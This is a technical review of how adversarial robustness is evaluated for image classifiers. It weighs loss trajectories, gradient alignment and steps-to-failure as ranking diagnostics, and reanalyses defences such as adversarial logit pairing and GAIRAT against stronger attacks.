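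$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x, y),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random change within the budget, so "random-point alignment" is a clearer name for the measure. Unlike the cosine between successive steps, it samples the whole box and doesn't depend on the path an attack takes.

Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within one epoch, random-point alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the clean input no longer pointed toward high loss, so the one-step attack moved in a nearly useless direction. The model had learned to resist that attack, but PGD could still find adversarial inputs.

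A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies small noise. When they set this filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find particular filters that caused the collapse.

High alignment doesn't make a model robust, though. The same ResNet-18 had a random-point alignment of about 0.85 at initialization, before it had learned to classify anything.

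Their remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the random-point alignment to the training loss as a penalty. It prevented the collapse in their tests on CIFAR-10 but took about three times as much compute as plain one-step training. They also showed that an earlier remedy, starting the one-step attack from a random point, prevents the collapse only at smaller budgets. It worked up to a budget of 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

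Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that they could drop GradAlign's alignment penalty and keep only the noise it adds to the images. Training methods therefore no longer have to optimise alignment directly. The link with linearity could still hold, since training on noisy images might keep the gradients aligned by itself.

Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than 20 fast methods with the same network and training settings in *FastAT Benchmark*. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign, which encourages a locally linear loss, reached 47.99% under AutoAttack after 5,612 seconds of training, while the newer LIET reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. ELLE, which also encourages local linearity, averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.27, so one run probably collapsed. Encouraging local linearity has not been the most reliable way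 to get robustness.

The cause of the collapse is less settled. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats it and backdoor attacks as cases of a model overfitting to a trigger. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, attributes it to weight drift that barely changes the training loss. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

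In finer measurements, this cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy collapsed only afterwards. Gradient direction therefore works as an early warning for a single model in training, which is a different use from ranking finished models.

Pan found that accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. Pan suggests that large logit margins flatten the loss until short attacks stall, but calls the argument a sketch. Flattening can't fully explain the result for signed steps, which ignore the gradient's size unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A change in the gradient's direction is the better-supported explanation.

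Pan's data also show that, among 1,000 validation images evaluated on one model, those that lost their robustness early had smaller logit margins on the clean image. An independently trained copy of the model partly reproduced the order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### How much gradients change in normal and robust networks

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, wanted to make attacks cheaper by reusing calculations from one step to the next, so they measured how much actually changes. They attacked a normally trained and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and recorded the relative gradient change,

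$$\frac{\|g_t - g_{t-1}\|}{\|g_t\|}$$

at the outputs of 18 layers. The averages here weight every layer equally.

| Recorded iteration | Normal: average | Normal: range | Robust: average | Robust: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.376–0.768 | 0.23 | 0.058–0.402 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.058–0.639 | 0.12 | 0.007–0.189 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.013–0.736 | 0.13 | 0.005–0.201 |

Gradients in the robust network changed about a third as much as those in the normal network. This fits the idea that adversarial training smooths the loss surface by penalising any sharp rise inside the box. Hou and colleagues' conclusion that gradients become very similar after a few iterations is a fair description of the robust network. In the normal network, however, the average change rose slightly after iteration 2, and the least stable layer was still changing by 0.736 at the end.

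These figures measure relative change, which depends on a gradient's length as well as its direction, so they differ from gradient alignment. A gradient that doubles in length without turning has a relative change of 0.5 and an alignment of 1. For a single pair of gradients, a relative change of 0.20 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.98, but with a change of 0.74 the cosine could be as low as about 0.68. Hou and colleagues also measured inside the network, and the paper doesn't explain the order of the layers, so it's unclear which column is closest to the input gradient.

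The bigger limitation for ranking is that only one of the two networks was defended, and almost any diagnostic can tell a defended network from an undefended one. The measurements don't show whether the gradient changes less in the more robust of two defended models.

### What theory predicts for each reading

Here, a relation is "firm" if it follows from the definitions and "weak" if a change in logit scale or a badly tuned attack can reverse it.

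| Reading | Expected change as robustness increases | Strength of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with a positive margin at the worst point in the box | Rises | Firm, but an attack may not find that point |
| Size of the logit margin | Rises | Moderate within one model, weak between models |
| Size of the probability margin | Rises | Moderate within one model, weak between models |
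| Cross-entropy at a given step | Falls | Weak between models |
| Speed of the early rise in loss | Falls | Weak between models |
| Plateau or jaggedness | No prediction | Describes how the attack is going |
| Gradient alignment | Higher with adversarial training than without | Weak, and no prediction between two defended models |
| Relative gradient change | Lower with adversarial training than without | Weak, and no prediction between two defended models |

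## A direct comparison of the diagnostics on three models

Theory doesn't firmly predict how the loss or the gradient alignment should differ between two defended models, so ranking models by them needs experimental support. Durgule's August 2026 preprint seems to be the most direct test so far. Durgule records the loss, the gradient alignment and the steps to failure in the same PGD runs on three models, and concludes that steps to failure separates the models best. The paper's results give that conclusion little support, mainly because Durgule compares readings from one budget with robust accuracies from another.

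### Three small networks

The dataset is Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 28×28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. All three models share a small architecture with two convolutional layers and about 50,000 parameters. Durgule trained one on clean images only, one with adversarial training at ε = 0.1 (the "0.1 model") and one with the same method at ε = 0.2 (the "0.2 model"). These ℓ∞ budgets are about three and six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

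The attack on the defended models is the same kind they were trained against, PGD-20 with a step size of ε/4. Robust accuracy is the worst of three restarts on all 10,000 test images, while the per-step readings come from a single start on 3,000 samples per model, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
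|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 model | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 model | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The clean-trained model's loss climbed rapidly, while the loss curves of the other two nearly coincided. Their mean losses after the last step were 0.388 and 0.440, and the areas under their curves differed by about 14%. Alignment at the first step averaged 0.758 (standard deviation 0.208) in the 0.1 model and stayed high, whereas in the 0.2 model it averaged 0.198 (standard deviation 0.300) and rose later in the attack.

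Durgule presents steps to failure as a histogram. According to the text, the clean-trained model peaks sharply at the first update, the 0.1 model has a scattered distribution, and the 0.2 model peaks at the last step, from inputs that survived the whole attack. The paper argues from this that steps to failure shows how well a model resists the attack, while the loss and the alignment describe how the attack moves.

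### The large gap in robust accuracy is at a different budget

Under attacks at ε = 0.1, the two defended models differ by only 0.052 in final loss, and their robust accuracies are also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Two models that resist an attack about equally well should have similar losses under it, so the matching curves are no evidence that the loss is a poor guide. The case against the loss relies on a gap of nearly 60 percentage points in robust accuracy, but that gap is at ε = 0.2.

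At ε = 0.2 the losses would probably have differed a lot. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, and the 0.1 model fails on about 90% of its clean-correct inputs at that budget, so its mean loss should be roughly 0.63 or higher. A single start might break slightly fewer inputs, which would lower this figure a little. Durgule recorded trajectories at both budgets but shows only those at ε = 0.1, so the fairer comparison at ε = 0.2 may not need a new experiment.

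The remaining 2.3-point gap at ε = 0.1 is hard to interpret. It is larger than sampling noise on 10,000 images, but training the same network again might change its robust accuracy by as much. Durgule repeated the experiments with three random seeds, but the accuracy table gives one figure per model and no spread. Training also stopped according to clean accuracy, so the saved model's robust accuracy depends partly on chance. If 0.388 is the 0.1 model's loss, as the order in the text suggests, the loss ranks the two models in the wrong order, though the difference is too small to mean much.

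### Most inputs should survive in both defended models

At ε = 0.1, robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy is about 85% for the 0.1 model and 89% for the 0.2 model, so slightly more than those shares of clean-correct inputs should survive a single start. Only about 455 and 326 of the 3,000 inputs per model should have a known step count, and the rest are censored. In both histograms, the bar for surviving inputs should therefore be by far the tallest.

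That doesn't match the description of a scattered distribution for one model and a peak at the end for the other. The shares expected at ε = 0.2, about 10% and 81%, match it much better. The histogram may show the ε = 0.2 recordings despite its caption, or the text may describe only the minority of inputs that failed. Readers can't tell which, because the paper gives no median, survival share or count for any of the three distributions. If the histogram comes from ε = 0.2, the paper compared step counts at the larger budget with losses at the smaller one.

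The accuracies also bound how well step counts could separate the two models at each budget. Suppose we pick one clean-correct input at random for each model and check which lasts longer under attack, counting a tie as half a win. The last row gives the range of probabilities that one model wins this comparison, allowing for every possible order of failure when both inputs fail.

| Expected from the accuracies | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
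|---|---|---|
| Share surviving in the 0.1 model | 85% | 10% |
| Share surviving in the 0.2 model | 89% | 81% |
| Chance that the 0.2 model's input lasts longer | 51–53% | 77–94% |

At ε = 0.1, the paper's stated setting for the comparison, step counts should distinguish the models barely better than chance. At ε = 0.2, they should separate the models well, but robust accuracy already does that.

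### Alignment does separate the two models

The mean alignments differ by 0.56, which is about two standard deviations. If the values are roughly normally distributed, an input to the 0.1 model has higher alignment than an input to the other defended model about 94% of the time. So at ε = 0.1, alignment separates the defended models far more clearly than step counts could.

The more robust of the two defended models has the lower alignment, although Hou and colleagues found that gradients changed less in a robust network than in a normal one. Durgule describes the clean-trained model's initial alignment as moderate. If that means between the defended models' values of 0.198 and 0.758, then ranking by alignment puts the model with no robustness in the middle. The paper is right that a robust model doesn't need high alignment, but its evidence is that the more robust model has less of it, which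 doesn't help alignment work as a measure of robustness. The gap between the two values also doesn't fit the abstract's claim that alignment patterns look similar across the defended models.

Durgule suggests that training at the larger budget produced a flatter loss surface, on which the attack takes a few steps to find a consistent direction. The surface may instead be uneven, causing PGD to do badly and the 0.2 model's robust accuracy to be overstated. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, which would help decide between these explanations, but names it as a next step.

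The paper acknowledges its other limits, a single dataset and a single small architecture. It also advises evaluators not to replace robust accuracy with per-step readings, and to report the attack settings alongside those readings. That advice is sound whichever reading turns out to be best. But comparing two defended models can't show which reading is best, because a diagnostic unrelated to robustness would still rank them correctly half the time.

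### Step counts on twelve stronger models

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) give better evidence on step counts in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, a paper about reducing the computation PGD needs. They attacked 12 defended models from RobustBench for up to 1,000 steps, starting from the clean image and using a step size of ε/4. They set ε to 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They reported how many steps the attack needed on the images where it succeeded.

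The last column of the table gives the number of model pairs in which the model with the higher mean step count also has the higher robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Models | Robust accuracy under PGD | Median steps to failure | Mean steps to failure | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42.70–67.52% | 3 for all | 3.58–3.88 | 3 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 38.93–48.19% | 2 for one, 3 for the rest | 2.95–7.96 | 3 of 6 |
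| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 59.05–62.01% | 3 for all | 3.18–4.77 | 2 of 3 |

The ImageNet models differ by 25 points in robust accuracy but have the same median number of steps to failure. Across the three datasets, the mean count orders 8 of 19 pairs correctly, slightly fewer than expected from guessing. Twelve models are too few to establish that the true relation is zero, but these results make it unlikely that failure times alone could rank defended models. The coarse step size is part of the reason, because most failures fall within a very narrow range of counts, and a smaller step might show more of the differences between models.

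Including the survivors produces a sensible ranking, but only because it reintroduces robust accuracy into the measure. For one ImageNet model, a ConvNeXt-L, the figures from Doldo and colleagues give an average of 751.4 steps per image that the model classified correctly before the attack, with survivors counted as 1,000. The 75.05% of these images that survive contribute 750.5 steps to that average, and the images that fail contribute less than one.

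### What the large correlation studies measured

Several groups have tested robustness measures on hundreds or thousands of models. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models by varying eight settings, including the architecture, the training method and the batch size. They computed 17 measures on the training images and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

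They mainly asked which measures predict the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. An appendix compares the same measures with robust accuracy on test images under PGD-10, which is more relevant to ranking models. The table gives τ over all the models for three of the measures.

| Measure, averaged over training images | τ when measured on clean images | τ when measured after PGD-10 |
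|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.14 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin | −0.14 | 0.60 |
| Length of the input gradient | −0.17 | −0.38 |

The loss after the attack is the last point of a loss trajectory, and its τ of −0.58 means that it orders about 79% of pairs correctly. This is much better than Durgule's conclusion would suggest. But the collection includes models with no adversarial training, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. The correlation is also unstable, with τ averaging −0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.43 among models trained with the same number of attack steps.

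For defended models, the loss looks like a much weaker predictor of robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues also fitted linear regressions that predict robust accuracy from this loss and one other measure, apparently using only models whose loss after the attack was at most 1.5. The worst pair explained 4% of the variance, so the loss alone can't have explained more than that. Overfitting is one likely reason. Robust accuracy on test images was high when the training loss was between 0.5 and 1.0, and pushing the loss lower tended to widen the gap between training and test. The loss on attacked test images might be a better predictor.

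The 17 measures use only the clean image and the end of the attack, so they include neither steps to failure nor the alignment between successive attack steps. Kim and colleagues ran ten-step attacks on every model, so they could have recorded both with little extra work.

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, ran four attacks at up to 11 budgets on an even larger set of 6,466 architectures, none of them adversarially trained. They stored the accuracy, average confidence and confusion matrix, but nothing from individual steps. They also tested two measures related to the loss surface, one based on how fast the outputs change with the input and the other on curvature. Both ranked the networks well at small budgets and poorly at large ones. I would expect this of measures that describe the surface near the clean image, and alignment at the first step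 may behave the same way.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reported a clear link between robustness and flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the model's weights change slightly. The link looked weaker in a larger study by Kim and colleagues, who tested the average-case version of this measure. Flatter models tended to have higher robust accuracy, but the absolute value of τ was only 0.42.

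### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing study would record all the per-step diagnostics on many defended models and compare the ranking from each with the ranking by the strongest available estimate of robust accuracy. It could use existing models, since RobustBench had 98 on its main CIFAR-10 track when Bunzel counted them, and Kim and colleagues have released pre-trained models with their code.

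The pool should exclude undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifier design, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. If half the pool were undefended, a diagnostic that could only distinguish defended from undefended models would order every mixed pair correctly and the other pairs at random. Its τ would be about 0.5, even though it would be useless for choosing between defences.

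The target for each model could be the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved on it, which the leaderboard already lists. Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when its gradient-free attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The study should mark models that trigger this warning, since their true robustness may be lower still.

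The diagnostics and the target must be measured at the same perturbation budget ε, and the study needs several budgets, because both the ranking of the models and the usefulness of a diagnostic can change with ε. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlated robust accuracy with benchmarks of how closely models resemble human vision, and some of the correlations changed substantially across three budgets.

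Steps to failure also needs to be compared with PGD robust accuracy. That accuracy is the last point on the survival curve, so any summary of the curve will correlate with the target to some extent. The comparison would show whether the earlier steps improve the prediction once the last point is known. They may have little room to do so. In the tests by Doldo and colleagues, PGD alone came within 1 point of the RobustBench figure for all but one ImageNet model, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. The most informative models would be those on which PGD and stronger attacks disagree, but there may not be many of them. Kim and colleagues compared PGD-10 with AutoAttack on 30 RobustBench models and found two clear exceptions to an otherwise almost linear relation.

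The robustness study should report τ separately for each architecture, training method and budget, including the worst result, and not just its average. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) tested 24 proposed predictors of how well ordinary networks perform on new data. None worked in every setting, and averages had hidden some of the failures.

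The number of models determines how small a correlation the study could detect. With 30 models, a diagnostic unrelated to robustness would have a τ beyond ±0.25 by chance about one time in twenty. With 98 models, that limit falls to about ±0.13.

The choice of test images also adds noise. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) used AutoAttack to rank ImageNet models on random sets of 10,000 images. The rank correlation with the ranking on all 50,000 images averaged only 0.907. A diagnostic that reached 0.9 on a fresh sample would therefore do about as well as AutoAttack.

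Recording the steps would take little compute. PGD-20 on 10,000 images for each of 98 models takes at most 19.6 million attack steps, fewer than the 29 million that Doldo and colleagues needed for standard PGD on one ImageNet model. The AutoAttack results at 8/255 are already public. Running AutoAttack at the other budgets would take the most compute, which limits how many models the study can include. Kim and colleagues estimated that attacking the training and test images of their full collection would take at least a year on six GPUs.

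Even if gradient alignment can't rank models by robustness, low alignment might identify the models on which PGD overestimates robust accuracy. The same recordings could be used to check this, by correlating alignment with the difference between the PGD result and the strongest estimate.

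## When a model takes more steps to break but is no more robust

A defence can slow an attack down without removing any adversarial inputs. This raises the step count a lot but doesn't improve robust accuracy if the attack runs long enough. The value of the slowdown depends mainly on how much time, computation or money the attacker needs for each extra step.

### The argument from attacker cost

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, argue for counting steps. They plot accuracy against attack strength, measured in attack iterations or queries to the model. If one defence drops to zero accuracy after 10 iterations and another after 100, they make the fairly modest claim that the second is more resistant to that particular attack, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

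Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, go further and argue that a defence helps if it forces the attacker to run more iterations for the same success rate. They concede that unlimited time and computing power will break any defence, but argue that attackers want to work quickly. Their defence modifies a trained network's activation function, which controls the signals that pass from one layer to the next. The usual function blocks negative signals, and theirs also blocks small positive ones. The defence also slows each iteration. Seven iterations against one of their networks took about five minutes with the defence and four without it.

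Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as the best attack requires. They want this assumption in every evaluation, whether its purpose is security, worst-case testing or comparing machines with people.

The timings from Erichson and colleagues favour the second view. If they cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which seems likely, one step against the defended network takes about 4 milliseconds per image. A 100-step attack then takes 0.4 seconds per image, and a 1,000-step attack 4 seconds. It is hard to imagine an attacker who could run the first but not the second. In cryptography, making a brute-force attack take ten times as much work is equivalent to adding a little over three bits to the key, which is too small a gain to advertise.

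The number of steps that one attack needs is only an upper bound on the number an attacker needs, because a better attack may need fewer. Erichson and colleagues' results illustrate how loose such measurements can be. They used two attacks that search for small successful perturbations and reported the average perturbation size as a percentage of the image's norm. On an adversarially trained network, their defence raised this figure from 6.4% to 44.4% under DeepFool, run for seven iterations, but only from 4.8% to 6.1% under a stronger attack run for up to 1,000 iterations. Most of the apparent gain under DeepFool therefore seems to come from its failure to find smaller perturbations.

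### When each query costs something

A limit on the attacker's effort is more reasonable when the defender can enforce it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can charge for queries, cap them, or block an account that sends thousands of nearly identical images. Carlini and colleagues accept a limit on the number of queries as part of a black-box threat model. They also say that a defence for a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model should be evaluated differently from a defence for a self-driving car.

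White-box step counts are still the wrong measure for this setting, because a remote attacker can't compute the gradient and may need many queries to estimate it for a single step. Dong and colleagues use a better measure, the number of queries. They allowed each of three attacks up to 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10 models, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks use the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. The table compares an adversarially trained model with a random self-ensemble, a defence that adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. The white-box row is for an iterative attack that is nearly the same as PGD.

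| Attack | Adversarial training | Random self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 48.3% | 23.5% |
| NES, limited queries | 65.5% | 79.7% |
| SPSA, limited queries | 61.1% | 78.7% |
| NATTACK, limited queries | 48.6% | 48.6% |

Under NES and SPSA, the random self-ensemble looks clearly better. Dong and colleagues think its noise spoils the gradient estimates that these two attacks rely on. NATTACK doesn't estimate a gradient, and under it the two models are equally robust at the same number of queries. An evaluator who wants to credit a defence for using up queries therefore has to try several query-limited attacks and report the result of the most efficient one. Attackers may also avoid the query limit by building adversarial inputs on their own substitute model and sending only the finished images.

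### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing was a defence for ImageNet classifiers that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018. It trains the network to give similar logits to a clean image and to an attacked version of it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits, $D$ measures the distance between two such vectors, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and δ* is the change that the training attack finds. The paper claimed 27.9% accuracy under attack at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack was targeted, meaning it tried to produce one particular wrong label, which the evaluator picks at random. This is harder than causing just any error, so resisting a targeted attack is weaker evidence of robustness.

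Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the model released with the defence. Using the defence's original evaluation code, they raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100, and accuracy fell significantly. They then ran their own standard PGD attack until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. The targeted version reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced its chosen label on 98.6% of images. The untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

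Loss curves showed that the attack generally needed more steps to converge on the model with logit pairing than on an undefended one, but at ε = 16/255 both ended with roughly 0% accuracy. Ranking the two by steps to failure would put the defended model first, even though they are about equally robust at this budget. Plots of the loss around individual images suggest why the attack was slower. Logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the loss surface bumpier, which makes it harder to increase the loss with gradient steps.

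This outcome is unsurprising given the training objective. The penalty compares the clean logits only with those at the point where the training attack ends up. Training can reduce it by making the logits stable throughout the box, as intended, or by making the surface so uneven that the attack ends up somewhere harmless. Engstrom and colleagues also note that, unlike in standard adversarial training, the main loss uses clean images and the training attack is targeted, so it doesn't search for the worst change in the box.

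The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% isn't purely an effect of running more steps. In private correspondence, the defence's developers accepted the result for the released model but said their paper's figures came from other, unreleased models. The increase from 20 to 100 steps with their own code is a cleaner comparison, though Engstrom and colleagues don't give the accuracy at each setting.

### Related logit methods

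Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the test to more models and to two methods from the same proposal that take less compute. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither trains on attacked images.

The table shows accuracy at ε = 16/255, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The 400-step attacks also use a step size of 4/255 instead of 2/255. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and the attacks on it are targeted.

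| Dataset and model | 10 steps, one start | 400 steps, one start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
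| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On both datasets, the model that does best under the short attack ends up well below adversarial training under the strongest one. Adversarial logit pairing on CIFAR-10 is an exception to the general collapse. It kept 10.7% accuracy, more than adversarial training did, so the method may have some value in some settings. Mosbach and colleagues can't tell whether the model is actually robust or their attack failed because the loss surface is distorted.

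On MNIST, the default 40-step attack left the logit squeezing model with 70.6% accuracy and the clean logit pairing model with 62.4%. A single run of 200 larger steps lowered these to 39.0% and 29.1%, and running that attack from 10,000 random starts lowered them to 5.0% and 4.1%. For some images, only a few of those starts led to an adversarial input. The same image would therefore have a finite step count from one start and a censored count from another, so its count depends largely on which random start is used.

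The argument about the attacker's compute is stronger here, because 10,000 runs of 200 steps add up to 2 million steps for a single image. But that total comes from repeating a generic attack until it happens to start in the right place. It is weak evidence of how many steps an attack designed for these models would need. On CIFAR-10, a single 400-step run had already removed most of the apparent robustness of logit squeezing.

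### GAIRAT, a defence built on step counts

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* proposes a training method, GAIRAT, that uses steps to failure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observe that even large networks have trouble fitting every attacked training image. GAIRAT therefore devotes the network's limited capacity to the images closest to the decision boundary, and estimates closeness by the fewest PGD steps needed to produce an error.

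For each training image, the algorithm sets a counter κ to zero and starts an attack of $K$ steps at the clean image. Before each step it checks the prediction and adds one to κ if the prediction is still right. The loss on the final attacked image then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

which the algorithm divides by the total weight of the batch. A very large λ gives every image the same weight and so returns standard adversarial training. All images also have equal weight during a burn-in period (the first 30 epochs in one experiment), because the counts mean little before the network has learned to classify. The table gives the weights for λ = 0 and $K$ = 10, before the division.

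| κ | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 (wrong before the attack) | 0.99995 |
| 2 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

At these settings, an image with κ = 10 has about 1/22,000 of the influence of one that the model gets wrong without any attack. The algorithm doesn't check the prediction after the tenth step, so κ = 10 covers both images that fail at that step and images that survive it. As training goes on, more images resist the training attack and so have little influence on training.

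Zhang and colleagues tested GAIRAT, which changes standard adversarial training only by reweighting the training images, on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, a large network. They found large gains in accuracy under attack. At the end of training, accuracy under PGD-20 was 53.76%, against 46.73% for standard adversarial training, while clean accuracy was about one point lower. Under a longer attack, with 40 steps from each of five random starts, GAIRAT's accuracy was 50.32%, against 46.08% for standard training.

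### More steps did not expose the problem

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and changed PGD only by multiplying the model's logits by 10 before computing the loss. This affects how the attack searches but not the model that classifies the finished image.

The last two rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues, who trained their own copies of both models with the same type of network.

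| Attack | Standard adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| 40 steps, five starts | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| PGD-20, logits × 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| 40 steps, five starts, logits × 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |
| PGD-100 | 49.43% | 58.74% |
| AutoAttack | 48.46% | 40.30% |

Scaling the logits weakens the attack on the standard model and strengthens it on GAIRAT. A fair comparison uses each model's lowest accuracy, which in the first four rows is 46.08% for standard training and 43.27% for GAIRAT. GAIRAT seemed seven points better under PGD-20 but is about three points worse in this comparison.

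Running PGD for longer would not have revealed this. Hitaj and colleagues note that PGD-200 with a very fine step size had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. More steps exposed the problem with adversarial logit pairing because its survival curve was still falling at step 20. GAIRAT's curve leveled off above the model's true robust accuracy, so an evaluator who applied the lesson of logit pairing and extended the attack tenfold would have concluded that the search was complete.

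Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the version trained only on CIFAR-10, though they suspected that it would be vulnerable. The results from Wang and colleagues confirm this, and the gap is larger than the logit-scaling attack had suggested. In their tests, GAIRAT beat standard training by 9 points under PGD-100 and lost by 8 under AutoAttack. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18, it scored 33.35% under AutoAttack and standard training scored 44.90%. (The original GAIRAT model had scored 59% under AutoAttack, but it had extra training images, so it isn't comparable with these models.)

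In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT resists PGD very well but some other attacks less well. They present this as a general limit of training against one attack. This understates the problem with GAIRAT, because standard adversarial training also uses only PGD, and its accuracy is barely lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

### Why scaling the logits helped the attack

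Hitaj and colleagues explain the result by saying that larger logits restore the gradient and give the attack a stronger signal. This can't fully explain the result for PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. A change in the gradient's direction seems more likely, because the gradient weights each rival class by its probability. If a model's logits are close together, all the rivals get substantial weight, and the attack moves in a combined direction that may not lead to any of them.

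Suppose the true class has a logit of 2, the strongest wrong class has 1.5 and eight other classes have 1. The strongest wrong class then gets only 17% of the total weight on wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to 95%, so the attack moves almost directly toward that class. Extra steps can't have this effect, because each one splits the weight among the wrong classes in the same way.

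The same reasoning would explain why scaling the logits hurts the attack on a model whose logits are already far apart. The strongest rival class dominates that model's gradient from the start, and larger logits only push the probability of the true class closer to 1 until the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

### A coarse count that depends on the path

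Wang and colleagues trace GAIRAT's weakness to the step count itself, which they criticize as discrete and path-dependent. The count has only 11 possible values when $K$ is 10, and it can change with the attack's route even if the start and end points stay the same.

Wang and colleagues' evidence on discreteness comes from CIFAR-10 training images. Some images with a count of 10 were not safe at all, although GAIRAT would give them almost no weight. They also compared the counts with the probability margin. Images with counts of 7 and 9 had similar typical margins, and many images had margins far from the average for their count. The two measures therefore disagree, but this doesn't prove that the margin is right.

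Their example of path-dependence is the image that survived 50 steps of ordinary PGD but failed under a better optimiser, at step 15 according to the text and step 14 according to a figure caption. In GAIRAT's formula with λ = 0 and a limit of 50 steps, a count of 50 gives the image a weight of 0.00005, and a count of 15 gives it a weight of 0.98. The choice of optimiser can therefore move the same image from almost no weight to almost the maximum.

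GAIRAT's typical settings make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues estimate an image's distance from the boundary as κ multiplied by the step size. Their ResNet-18 experiments used a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, so an image with κ = 10 has an estimated distance of 20/255, which is 2.5 times the budget. An attack that starts from the clean image can use up the budget in four steps, so distance can account for at most four of the steps in κ. Yet the weight changes fastest just above that limit, falling from 0.88 at κ = 4 to 0.12 at κ = 6, where extra steps no longer measure distance.

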